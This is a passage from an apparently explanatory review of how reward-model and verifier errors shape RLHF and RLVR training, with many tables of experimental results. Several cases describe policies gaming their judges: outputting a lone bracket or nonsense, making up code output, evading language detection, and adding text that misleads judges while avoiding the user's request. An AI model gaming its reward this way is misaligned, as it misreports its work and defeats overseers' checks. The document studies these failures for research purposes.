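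These results confirm that low variance can slow training, but they are weaker evidence that variance matters more than accuracy. Ranking the five trained models by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so either could explain why some work better than others. Only the sixth model clearly separates the two, and its designers built it to teach slowly. It works much like the true reward with half of the prompts switched off.

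The correlations also vary widely between settings. The table below shows how well each measure predicted the gain in true reward after one epoch. The last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers.

| Setting | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (main experiment) | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
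| Pythia-1B, different way of rescaling scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold judge | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The main experiment gives by far the strongest result for variance, and each correlation is based on only six reward models. Variance was a much better predictor of how fast the policy's score rose under the reward model used for training, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. This is what the theory would suggest, since variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in the right direction.

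### Tests with public reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies with four publicly available reward models, none of them designed to have unusual variance. The table shows the gain in true reward, with the best result for each policy in bold. Standard deviations over three runs range from 0.003 to 0.017.

| Policy | GRM-Gemma (2B) | GRM-Llama (3B) | RM-Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
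|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | **0.176** | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | **0.167** | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | **0.124** | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | **0.099** | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model depends on the policy, as Theorem 3 predicts, although some margins are small enough to be noise. Malik and colleagues likewise found that success in RLHF depends on whether the policy and reward model come from the same model lineage.

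But choosing the reward model with the highest variance would never have found the best one here. That model was RM-Gemma for all six policies, and it never gave the best result because it was also the least accurate. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on the policy's own answers would have found the best one in four of the six cases, counting one tie. So among ordinary reward models, variance looks more like a minimum requirement than a quantity to maximise.

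### Ties in a group of eight

Low variance is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight, and GRPO turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a judge checks eight answers against a single criterion, either with true/false verdicts or with ratings from 0 to 10 divided by 10:

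| Scores | Tied pairs | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All eight true | 28 of 28 | 0 for every answer |
| Seven true, one false | 21 of 28 | +0.38 for seven answers, −2.65 for one |
| Four true, four false | 12 of 28 | +1 for four answers, −1 for four |
| Ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 5 of 28 | +1.81, +0.77 (twice), −0.26 (three times), −1.29 (twice) |

The first and last rows could describe the same eight answers. A judge that calls all eight acceptable may be right every time, but the policy learns nothing from its verdicts. The ratings differ between answers, so the policy can learn which to favor, but this helps only if the ratings reflect real differences in quality.

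A rubric with several criteria allows more possible scores but does not eliminate ties. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six answers in a group score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. In their experiments, ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of groups in which every answer had the same score in seven. They attribute the better policies to these reductions.

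A judge can have both finer scores and better accuracy, which makes it hard to tell which one helps. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on science questions with GRPO, using two judges. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and gives each criterion a probability. The other was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote yes/no verdicts. The probe led to the better policy (0.643 against 0.594), but it also agreed better with the labels on a fixed set of answers (F1 of 0.835 against 0.609).

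Uniform groups are common with right/wrong verdicts. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, all the verdicts in a group of eight agree with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 66% when p is 0.95. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems.

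Breaking ties artificially does not help. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding made-up answers with a score of zero to a group in which every real answer is correct. Adding eight of them to a group of eight raises the advantage of each correct answer from 0 to 0.97, but the paper reports that larger advantages did not improve performance.

Partial credit can hinder learning even when it rewards real progress. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work well.

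### Does dividing by the standard deviation remove the problem?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the effect of scale. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and so do scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO should therefore largely undo the thousandfold shrinking that made Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate model slow. They trained with that model using RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide, and report GRPO results only for the public reward models, so their most striking result may not carry over to GRPO.

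Lopsided groups still shrink the update when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For right/wrong scores, Bay and Yearick prove that the update equals this standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average update directions for right and wrong answers. Without the division, the variance replaces the standard deviation. In a group of eight with four correct answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. With seven correct answers, they are 0.33 and 0.11. If the difference in directions stays the same, going from four correct answers to seven shrinks the update by about a third with the division and by more than half without it. The update is zero either way when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

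Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores also amplifies noise. Suppose a judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the real differences between answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors make up about 1% of the total variance. If the real differences shrink to 0.05, the errors make up half of it, and GRPO still scales the scores to the same spread. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

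Experiments on whether to divide point in different directions:

- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity with a learned reward model, whose scores are noisy. It made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.
- In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a run without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak on open-ended tasks.
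- *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Without the division, the share of correctly formatted answers was 0%, against 76% with it, on average over five runs.

These results suggest that dividing is safer when scores are reliable or when rewards on different scales must be combined, and riskier when a learned judge gives similar answers slightly different scores.

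### Variance at the start is not enough

A later paper, *MMR1* (2025), supports a link between variance and progress by proving that, for a basic training algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. It uses this result to choose training prompts. But the improvement is in the reward model's own score, which may not reflect better answers.

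Shang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original theorems, show that reward variance at the start of training can be misleading even when the true reward is known. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time and bad answers otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The reward variance is about 0.54. If a faulty reward model also scores the mediocre answer −1, the variance drops to about 0.04, and Theorem 1 allows much slower training. Yet the policy can learn the best answer sooner with the faulty model. Under the true reward, it first learns to give the mediocre answer almost every time, which makes the variance collapse, and it can then remain stuck for a very long time.

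## Which of a judge's mistakes matter once a model is trained against it?

The most harmful mistakes are those that reward bad answers the policy can learn to repeat. Training makes such answers more common, so a mistake that affects one answer in a hundred at the start can affect nearly every answer by the end. Wrongly rejecting good answers usually does less damage, because the policy can often find another good answer that the judge accepts. Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, and developers usually measure it before training changes how often each occurs.

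### Why training amplifies wrongly accepted answers

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Training reinforces false positives just as it reinforces correct answers, but false negatives tend to disappear as the policy moves to correct answers that the verifier accepts.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this process for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a policy on automatically checked answers. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the policy's true accuracy is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 40% to 90% and q from 30% to 80%. The average score more than doubles, but true accuracy falls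 from 28% to 18%.

True accuracy falls whenever p × (growth of q) exceeds (1 − q) × (growth of p). The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong answers become a larger share of those accepted, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the verifier accepts more answers.

Two effects determine whether q grows. The first is generalisation. A model that learns to prefer correct answers to rejected ones may also come to favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones, or the reverse. The second is the direct effect of rewarding wrongly accepted answers. It always pushes q up, and it tends to strengthen as q rises because these answers then supply more of the training signal.

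In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one correct answer, one wrongly accepted answer and one rejected answer, with a separate parameter for each. Then q grows only if it already exceeds 50%, so the more common of the two accepted answers crowds out the other. If the policy generalises between answers, q can start to grow below 50%. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, true accuracy improved when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%.

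Gao and colleagues documented the same rise and fall in 2022, in their experiments with a gold judge. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the formula d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The coefficient α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks when ln d = α/β − 1, so for the same α, a policy can train longer against a reward model with a smaller β before quality drops.

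### Random mistakes mostly slow training down

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, whatever the answers look like. Correct answers then score 1 − b on average and wrong ones score a, a gap of 1 − a − b. If both error rates are 20%, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The policy still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. If a and b add up to more than 1, wrong answers score higher on average and training makes the policy worse.

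*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), which also concludes that perfect learning is possible as long as the gap is positive. Random mistakes don't depend on what an answer contains, so the policy cannot learn to trigger them.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested how much random error a policy can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. With a set probability, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers to the same problem. They then graded the policy on 90 other problems, using the correct test results.

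Without errors, the policy scored 0.890. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than 0.01, inverting 30% lowered it by 0.02, and inverting 40% or more lowered it substantially. These averages come from three to six runs per setting and are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

The same error rate can do more damage if the errors fall differently. Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns, each with a 10% chance of inverting a result:

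| What the errors invert | Best score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 ± 0.010 | 4 |
| All tests for all answers in a group | 0.891 ± 0.015 | 6 |
| One test for all answers in a group | 0.893 ± 0.003 | 2 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 ± 0.011 | 2 |
| One test for one answer | 0.854 ± 0.013 | 2 |

Inverting a whole group reverses every comparison within it. If this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average training signal is 1 − 2p times the original, and correct comparisons still outnumber reversed ones as long as p is below one half. Errors in single answers instead scramble the order within a group, which is what GRPO learns from. Two runs per error pattern are too few to show how large the difference is, but the 20% tolerance comes from one of the milder patterns. The errors also changed each time the policy attempted a problem, whereas a real verifier is likely to repeat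 its mistakes.

Random false negatives can do more damage than random false positives. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on school mathematics by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) in which they did. This may be because a competent policy gets most easy questions right. If 80% of its answers are correct, a false-negative rate of 20% makes 16% of all scores wrong, while a false-positive rate of 20% makes only 4% wrong.

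### Mistakes with a pattern can stop or reverse learning

Most real verifiers make systematic mistakes, which depend on the question or the answer. For example, a rule may always reject an unusual format, and an LLM judge may accept any answer that contains a certain phrase. The policy can learn to avoid the format and include the phrase.

Egashira and colleagues added such mistakes to an exact verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B solved about 20% of the problems before training and about 90% after training with the exact verifier.

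| Mistake built into the verifier | Type | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Either | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects a common mathematical format | False negative | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects answers written in English | False negative | Much slower learning |
| Accepts numbers close to the right one | False positive | Stops improving too early |
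| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | False positive | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | False positive | Falls to nearly zero |

The verifier that rejected English began with a false-negative rate near 100% and would look almost useless on a static test. The policies still improved, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to make the language-detection software misclassify its answers. However, false negatives can block learning completely if the verifier rejects every answer to some kind of question, because the policy then has no accepted answer to learn from.

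Accepting nearly correct numbers had the opposite effect. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the policies wrote. Nearly every answer then earned full marks, so the policies had little left to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that this verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those above the right answer or only those below it. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but it trained worse policies, especially with OLMo.

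Suppose the right answer is 100 and a policy's arithmetic is unreliable. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the policy's safest target is 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, so training pushes the policy away from the right answer.

This reversal avoids several problems with the cases described earlier. Both verifiers give verdicts on the same scale and were used to train the same policies, and an exact check measured the outcome. The researchers designed the verifiers' mistakes by hand, so the main doubt is how often real verifiers make similar ones.

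The two trigger words show what separates a stalled policy from a ruined one. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly solved the problem as before. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger:

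- If it is positive, answers with the trigger are better than average. Rewarding the trigger usually makes learning stop early, even if the trigger is rare at first.
- If it is negative and the trigger is common, training reinforces a harmful habit and accuracy collapses.
- If it is negative and the trigger is rare, the trigger tends to disappear before the policy learns to use it.

A verifier's overall error rate doesn't show which answers it gets wrong. Two verifiers that each wrongly accept 5% of answers could lead to very different policies, depending on what those answers have in common.

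### Generous and strict verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues compared a wider range of judge mistakes on a task where quality can be measured exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy being trained must explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. With only 124,416 possible situations, a program can work out exactly which features matter and score any explanation.

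Before training, they measured each flawed verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. Random guessing would give 0.5. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier and scored the result exactly. The model's score before training was 0.731. Where the last column has a second figure, it comes from a second run.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
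|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
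| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Higher selection error generally went with worse results, except in the last row, where the verifier checked only the decision. That verifier could not tell a good explanation from a bad one, yet the policy trained against it finished ahead of several others. In 137 of 150 training steps all the scores in a group were equal, so the policy learned nothing, which can do less harm than learning a bad habit. This reversal is unreliable, though. In a replication with different software, one policy trained against a decision-only verifier lost 0.094 compared with exact training, about as much as a policy whose verifier rewarded any sufficient set of features.

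That verifier was easy to exploit because adding irrelevant features never lowered the score. By the end, the policies trained against it were citing about eight features, even when three settled the decision. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features encouraged the same padding.

Random errors did more damage here than in the Python experiment, but the error rates are not comparable because they apply to different things. If a verifier independently misreads each of ten features 15% of the time, the chance that it misreads at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

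Arunkumar and colleagues also compared verifiers that scored explanations too high with those that scored them too low. For the same selection error, and allowing for steps in which the policy learned nothing, the verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage. The replication gave a ratio of 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size. The damage from rewarding any sufficient set of features was 0.218 in the original experiments but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replication runs.

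### A mathematics verifier that the policy learned to fool

The same problem has appeared with a verifier that nobody designed to fail. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wanted to fix the false negatives of rule-based verifiers, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected many correct ones written in unfamiliar forms, such as 45° for π/4. They kept the rules and added a language model to recheck every answer the rules rejected.

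When a general-purpose model of 1.5 billion parameters served as the second checker, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. False negatives had therefore been lowering the score, and more training with the rules alone did not make up the difference.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the checker on about 20,000 examples. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. A developer would probably have chosen the fine-tuned version, but it trained a worse policy:

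| Training questions | Rules only | With the original checker | With the fine-tuned checker | With general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | – | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (mixed subjects) | 41.4 | – | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The last row gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. General-verifier is another fine-tuned model of the same size. All scores come from the best point in each run, so they understate how badly some runs ended. On DeepScaleR, the score from the fine-tuned checker rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o, the gold judge, rated the same policy's answers lower and lower. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of nonsense, which the checker accepted as correct.

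The static test missed this weakness because its answers were models' attempts to solve the problems. A checker can score very well on such answers without ever having to reject a lone bracket.

The case for a reversal is weaker than it looks from the checker's scores alone. On DeepScaleR, the complete verifier, which combines rules with the checker, had a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.968 before fine-tuning, and 0.983 and 0.973 after it, so the two systems were almost tied. The results are stronger evidence that a verifier can improve slightly on a static test while developing a serious new weakness that the test doesn't detect.

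Fine-tuning is not always harmful, since general-verifier was far more accurate than the original checker on the static test and beat the rules on all three datasets. The weakness also existed before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues fooled the original checker with empty symbols 23.6% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 29.5% of the time. They suggest that the policy was not strong enough to find the original checker's weaknesses. If so, a judge that is safe for one policy may fail with a more capable one.

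They also tested xVerify-3B-Ia, a checker that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. It accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers in the main attack categories, and a policy trained against it showed no sign of exploiting it. Like the hardened reward models of Tamber and colleagues, it is useful partly because of how it handles answers that an ordinary test set does not contain.

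### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also pass a test by relying on a clue that happens to point to the better answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is upset about a failed presentation. One reply is kind and uses bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. The judge correctly prefers the kind reply, but the reason it gives is that bullet points make the reply easier to read. The test counts this verdict as correct, but during training the policy can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to unkind replies.

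To measure this, Lai and colleagues studied judges that write an explanation before their verdict. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair of answers and then decided whether the judge's explanation matched it. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose explanation does not match. The fidelity score is the share of all verdicts that are correct and have a matching explanation:

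fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

Each judge was used to train Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. The judges' figures in the table come from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | Collapsed |
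| Qwen3-14B trained on labels only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B trained on labels and explanations | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed by only 0.6 points in accuracy and nearly tied on two other preference tests. Yet the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse as its reward rose. This is technically a reversal, but the accuracy gap is too small to be strong evidence of one. The result is better evidence that judges with similar accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness.

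Spurious correctness is a plausible cause of the collapse, but this comparison does not prove it, because the two judges differ in size and training. In the third row, training Qwen3-14B on labels alone made it slightly more accurate and lowered its fidelity score by 4.4 points, yet the policy's average did not fall. Training on explanations as well gave the best policy, but that judge was also the most accurate. Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues compared, fidelity tracked policy quality much more closely than accuracy did.

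The measure may favour judges that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, which both writes the reference explanations and decides what matches them. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself tested as a judge, its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, the lowest of any model. The measure can also penalise good explanations that differ from the reference, and the explanation a judge writes may not be what determined its verdict.

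### When the policy fools the gold judge too

Most of these experiments depend on a trustworthy measure of the outcome, and a gold judge can fail in the same way as the judge it checks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, which served as the gold judge. Some gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. The researchers measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, and then trained policies against each judge.

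| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rises, then collapses |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, learns to reason from scores alone | 85.99 | Falls as its own score rises |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | Keeps rising |

The 4B judge agreed less with the gold judge than the 14B judge did, but its policies reached far higher gold scores. The 8B judge in the third row agreed with the gold judge almost exactly as well as the 4B judge did, but training against it had the opposite outcome. Going by the gold score, this would be one of the largest reversals in the literature.

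But the policies had not become that good. When Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 answers from one of the most successful policies, they found that it consistently avoided the user's request and added text that misled the judge into giving a high score. This misled the gold judge even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. It also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy, which began as Llama-3.1-8B, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

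A likely explanation is that judges that imitate the gold judge's reasoning also inherit its blind spots. If a policy exploits a blind spot that only the small judge has, the gold judge scores it lower and the researchers can see the failure. If the gold judge has the same blind spot, it also rewards the exploit, so the researchers can mistake the failure for success.

The same could happen in any experiment graded by a single language model, including Zhang and colleagues' comparison of ratings with true/false verdicts. Grades from answer keys, unit tests and human readers are stronger evidence.

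### When higher agreement does protect

If two judges make the same kinds of mistake and one makes them less often, the more accurate judge should be more useful. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found this with two LLM judges, which decided whether medical or science answers met the criteria in a rubric. The researchers compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

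They tracked the damage by measuring an exploitation rate every 25 steps. The rate covers the criteria that the judge has just begun to count as satisfied and gives the weighted share that all three panel members reject.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
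| Exploitation rate, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Final trend on HealthBench | Peaks at step 200, then declines | Still improving at the end |

When GPT-4o-mini was wrong, it was also more likely than GPT-OSS-120B to be too generous. In science, it wrongly credited a criterion in 19.8% of all its verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%.

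Both judges credited answers that met only part of a criterion, read in claims that the answer never made, or accepted the right topic in place of the precise point. GPT-4o-mini made these mistakes about seven times as often, but in nearly the same proportions. This may be why agreement was a good guide here, because it compared how often the judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In the arithmetic experiment with one-sided errors, by contrast, the more accurate verifier made a more harmful kind of mistake.

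Plesner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced unit tests with two LLM judges. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the larger judge and 0.900 for real tests. Each LLM judge figure comes from one run, and the researchers measured each judge on its own policy's answers, so the worse policy may partly explain the smaller judge's lower precision.

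Better agreement cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel preferred the new policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalised errors or padding. The judge's 92% agreement with the panel measures only how similarly they applied these criteria.

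Quality still fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, overall quality without the rubric fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 for GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of judge and subject, but the difference was in the same direction in both subjects.

### Spotting wrongly accepted answers during training

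You can't tell from a rising score whether a policy is improving or exploiting the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the prompts, answers, scores and updates is not enough to tell. The verifier could give identical scores in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where many are wrong. Training uses only the scores, so it runs the same way in both worlds and leaves the same record.

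The proof covers monitors with no independent knowledge of which answers are correct. A person who sees a policy answer "{" to every question knows something is wrong because they know what an answer looks like. A language model can sometimes supply similar knowledge. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how likely the policy was, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it would write if it saw the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. It requires no outside judge, but the proof rules out any guarantee that it will always work.

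Checking some of the accepted answers supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to set rules, with a verifier that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and the model had already learned to copy it some of the time. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from the errors, the model's accuracy was 95.2%. Checking every accepted answer raised accuracy only to 97.2%.

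Occasional exact checks also helped in the arithmetic experiments. Egashira and colleagues switched to the exact verifier for one step in ten, which was mostly enough to keep policies improving when they would otherwise have stopped early. Policies that would otherwise have collapsed needed the exact verifier every second step.

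## When is the test set out of date or wrong?

A judge can also lose agreement because the held-out labels describe answers that the policy no longer writes, or because the labels are mistaken. The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that the labels are a fair standard. When they aren't, a developer who keeps the judge with the higher agreement score may keep the worse judge.

### Why retraining can lower the score on old answers

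Ackermann and colleagues point out that the reward model with the lowest possible loss on the starting policy's answers is generally not the one with the lowest possible loss on a later policy's answers. A developer who replaces the first model with the second should therefore expect an equal or higher loss on the old test set, even though the new model suits the current policy better. The conflict disappears only if the policy has not changed or if one reward model can achieve the lowest possible loss on both sets of answers.

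This argument concerns loss, but accuracy can behave the same way. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, and the one trained only on on-policy answers was the most accurate on the policy's answers and the least accurate on the dataset's own answers.

New labels would solve the problem but cost money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels and give each pair a weight:

weight = (current probability of both answers) / (starting policy's probability of both answers)

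If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the preferred answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. Pairs the policy no longer produces get weights near zero. Retraining the reward model with these weights led to better policies on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

The weights can become extreme for long answers. If every word becomes 1% more likely, a 500-word answer becomes about 145 times as likely, so a few pairs can dominate the training. The guaranteed limit on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight rises from 1 to 10, keeping the same limit takes about 100 times as many labels.

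### Training a judge on the policy's own answers

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues tested how much it matters whose answers a judge learns from. The experiments also appear in the longer report *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). The policy was Qwen3-1.7B and the judge was Qwen3-32B, which reasons before giving a verdict.

The team sampled 16 answers to each problem from the policy, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled them right or wrong. The team trained the judge on 18,774 examples to predict these labels, then trained the policy on 3,000 mathematics problems, with the judge scoring its answers without access to the answer key. The team also trained two other versions of the judge on answers from different models.

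| Judge used to train the policy | Answers the judge learned from | Policy's average on five mathematics contests |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 35.20 |
| Qwen3-32B with instructions only | – | 41.88 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.08 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | 40.41 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B (the policy) | 43.41 |

Training on the policy's answers raised the judge's accuracy on held-out answers from 70.25% to 81.12% and helped the policy. The other two judges also became more accurate on held-out answers from the models they had learned from, but they trained slightly worse policies than the judge that was only given instructions.

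Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the other two judges failed to generalise to the policy's answers. The comparison doesn't confirm this explanation, because it gives each judge's accuracy only on answers from its own source. These figures also can't be compared with each other, because Llama's answers were the easiest to judge and Qwen3-8B's the hardest.

The policy gain from 41.88 to 43.41 is also less certain than it looks, because most of it comes from one contest, HMMT24, where the score rose from 26.7 to 33.3. On HMMT25, the score fell by 3.5 points. Without HMMT24, the gain is only about 0.3 points, though the lead over the two judges trained on other models' answers is still about 1.3. The evidence for training the judge on the policy's answers instead of another model's is therefore stronger than the evidence for training it at all. On physics problems, which the training did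 not cover, the on-policy judge also led to a better policy than the untrained judge did (18.75 against 16.48).

### Accurate on current answers, but no more useful

Even accuracy on the policy's own answers did not fully predict the results. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested judges that could see the answer key:

| Judge | Sees the answer key | Accuracy | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
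| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 56.62% | 38.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on its own answers | No | 56.88% | 37.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 70.25% | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 70.62% | 40.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | No | 81.12% | 43.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 87.12% | 41.16 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | Yes | 92.38% | 43.24 |

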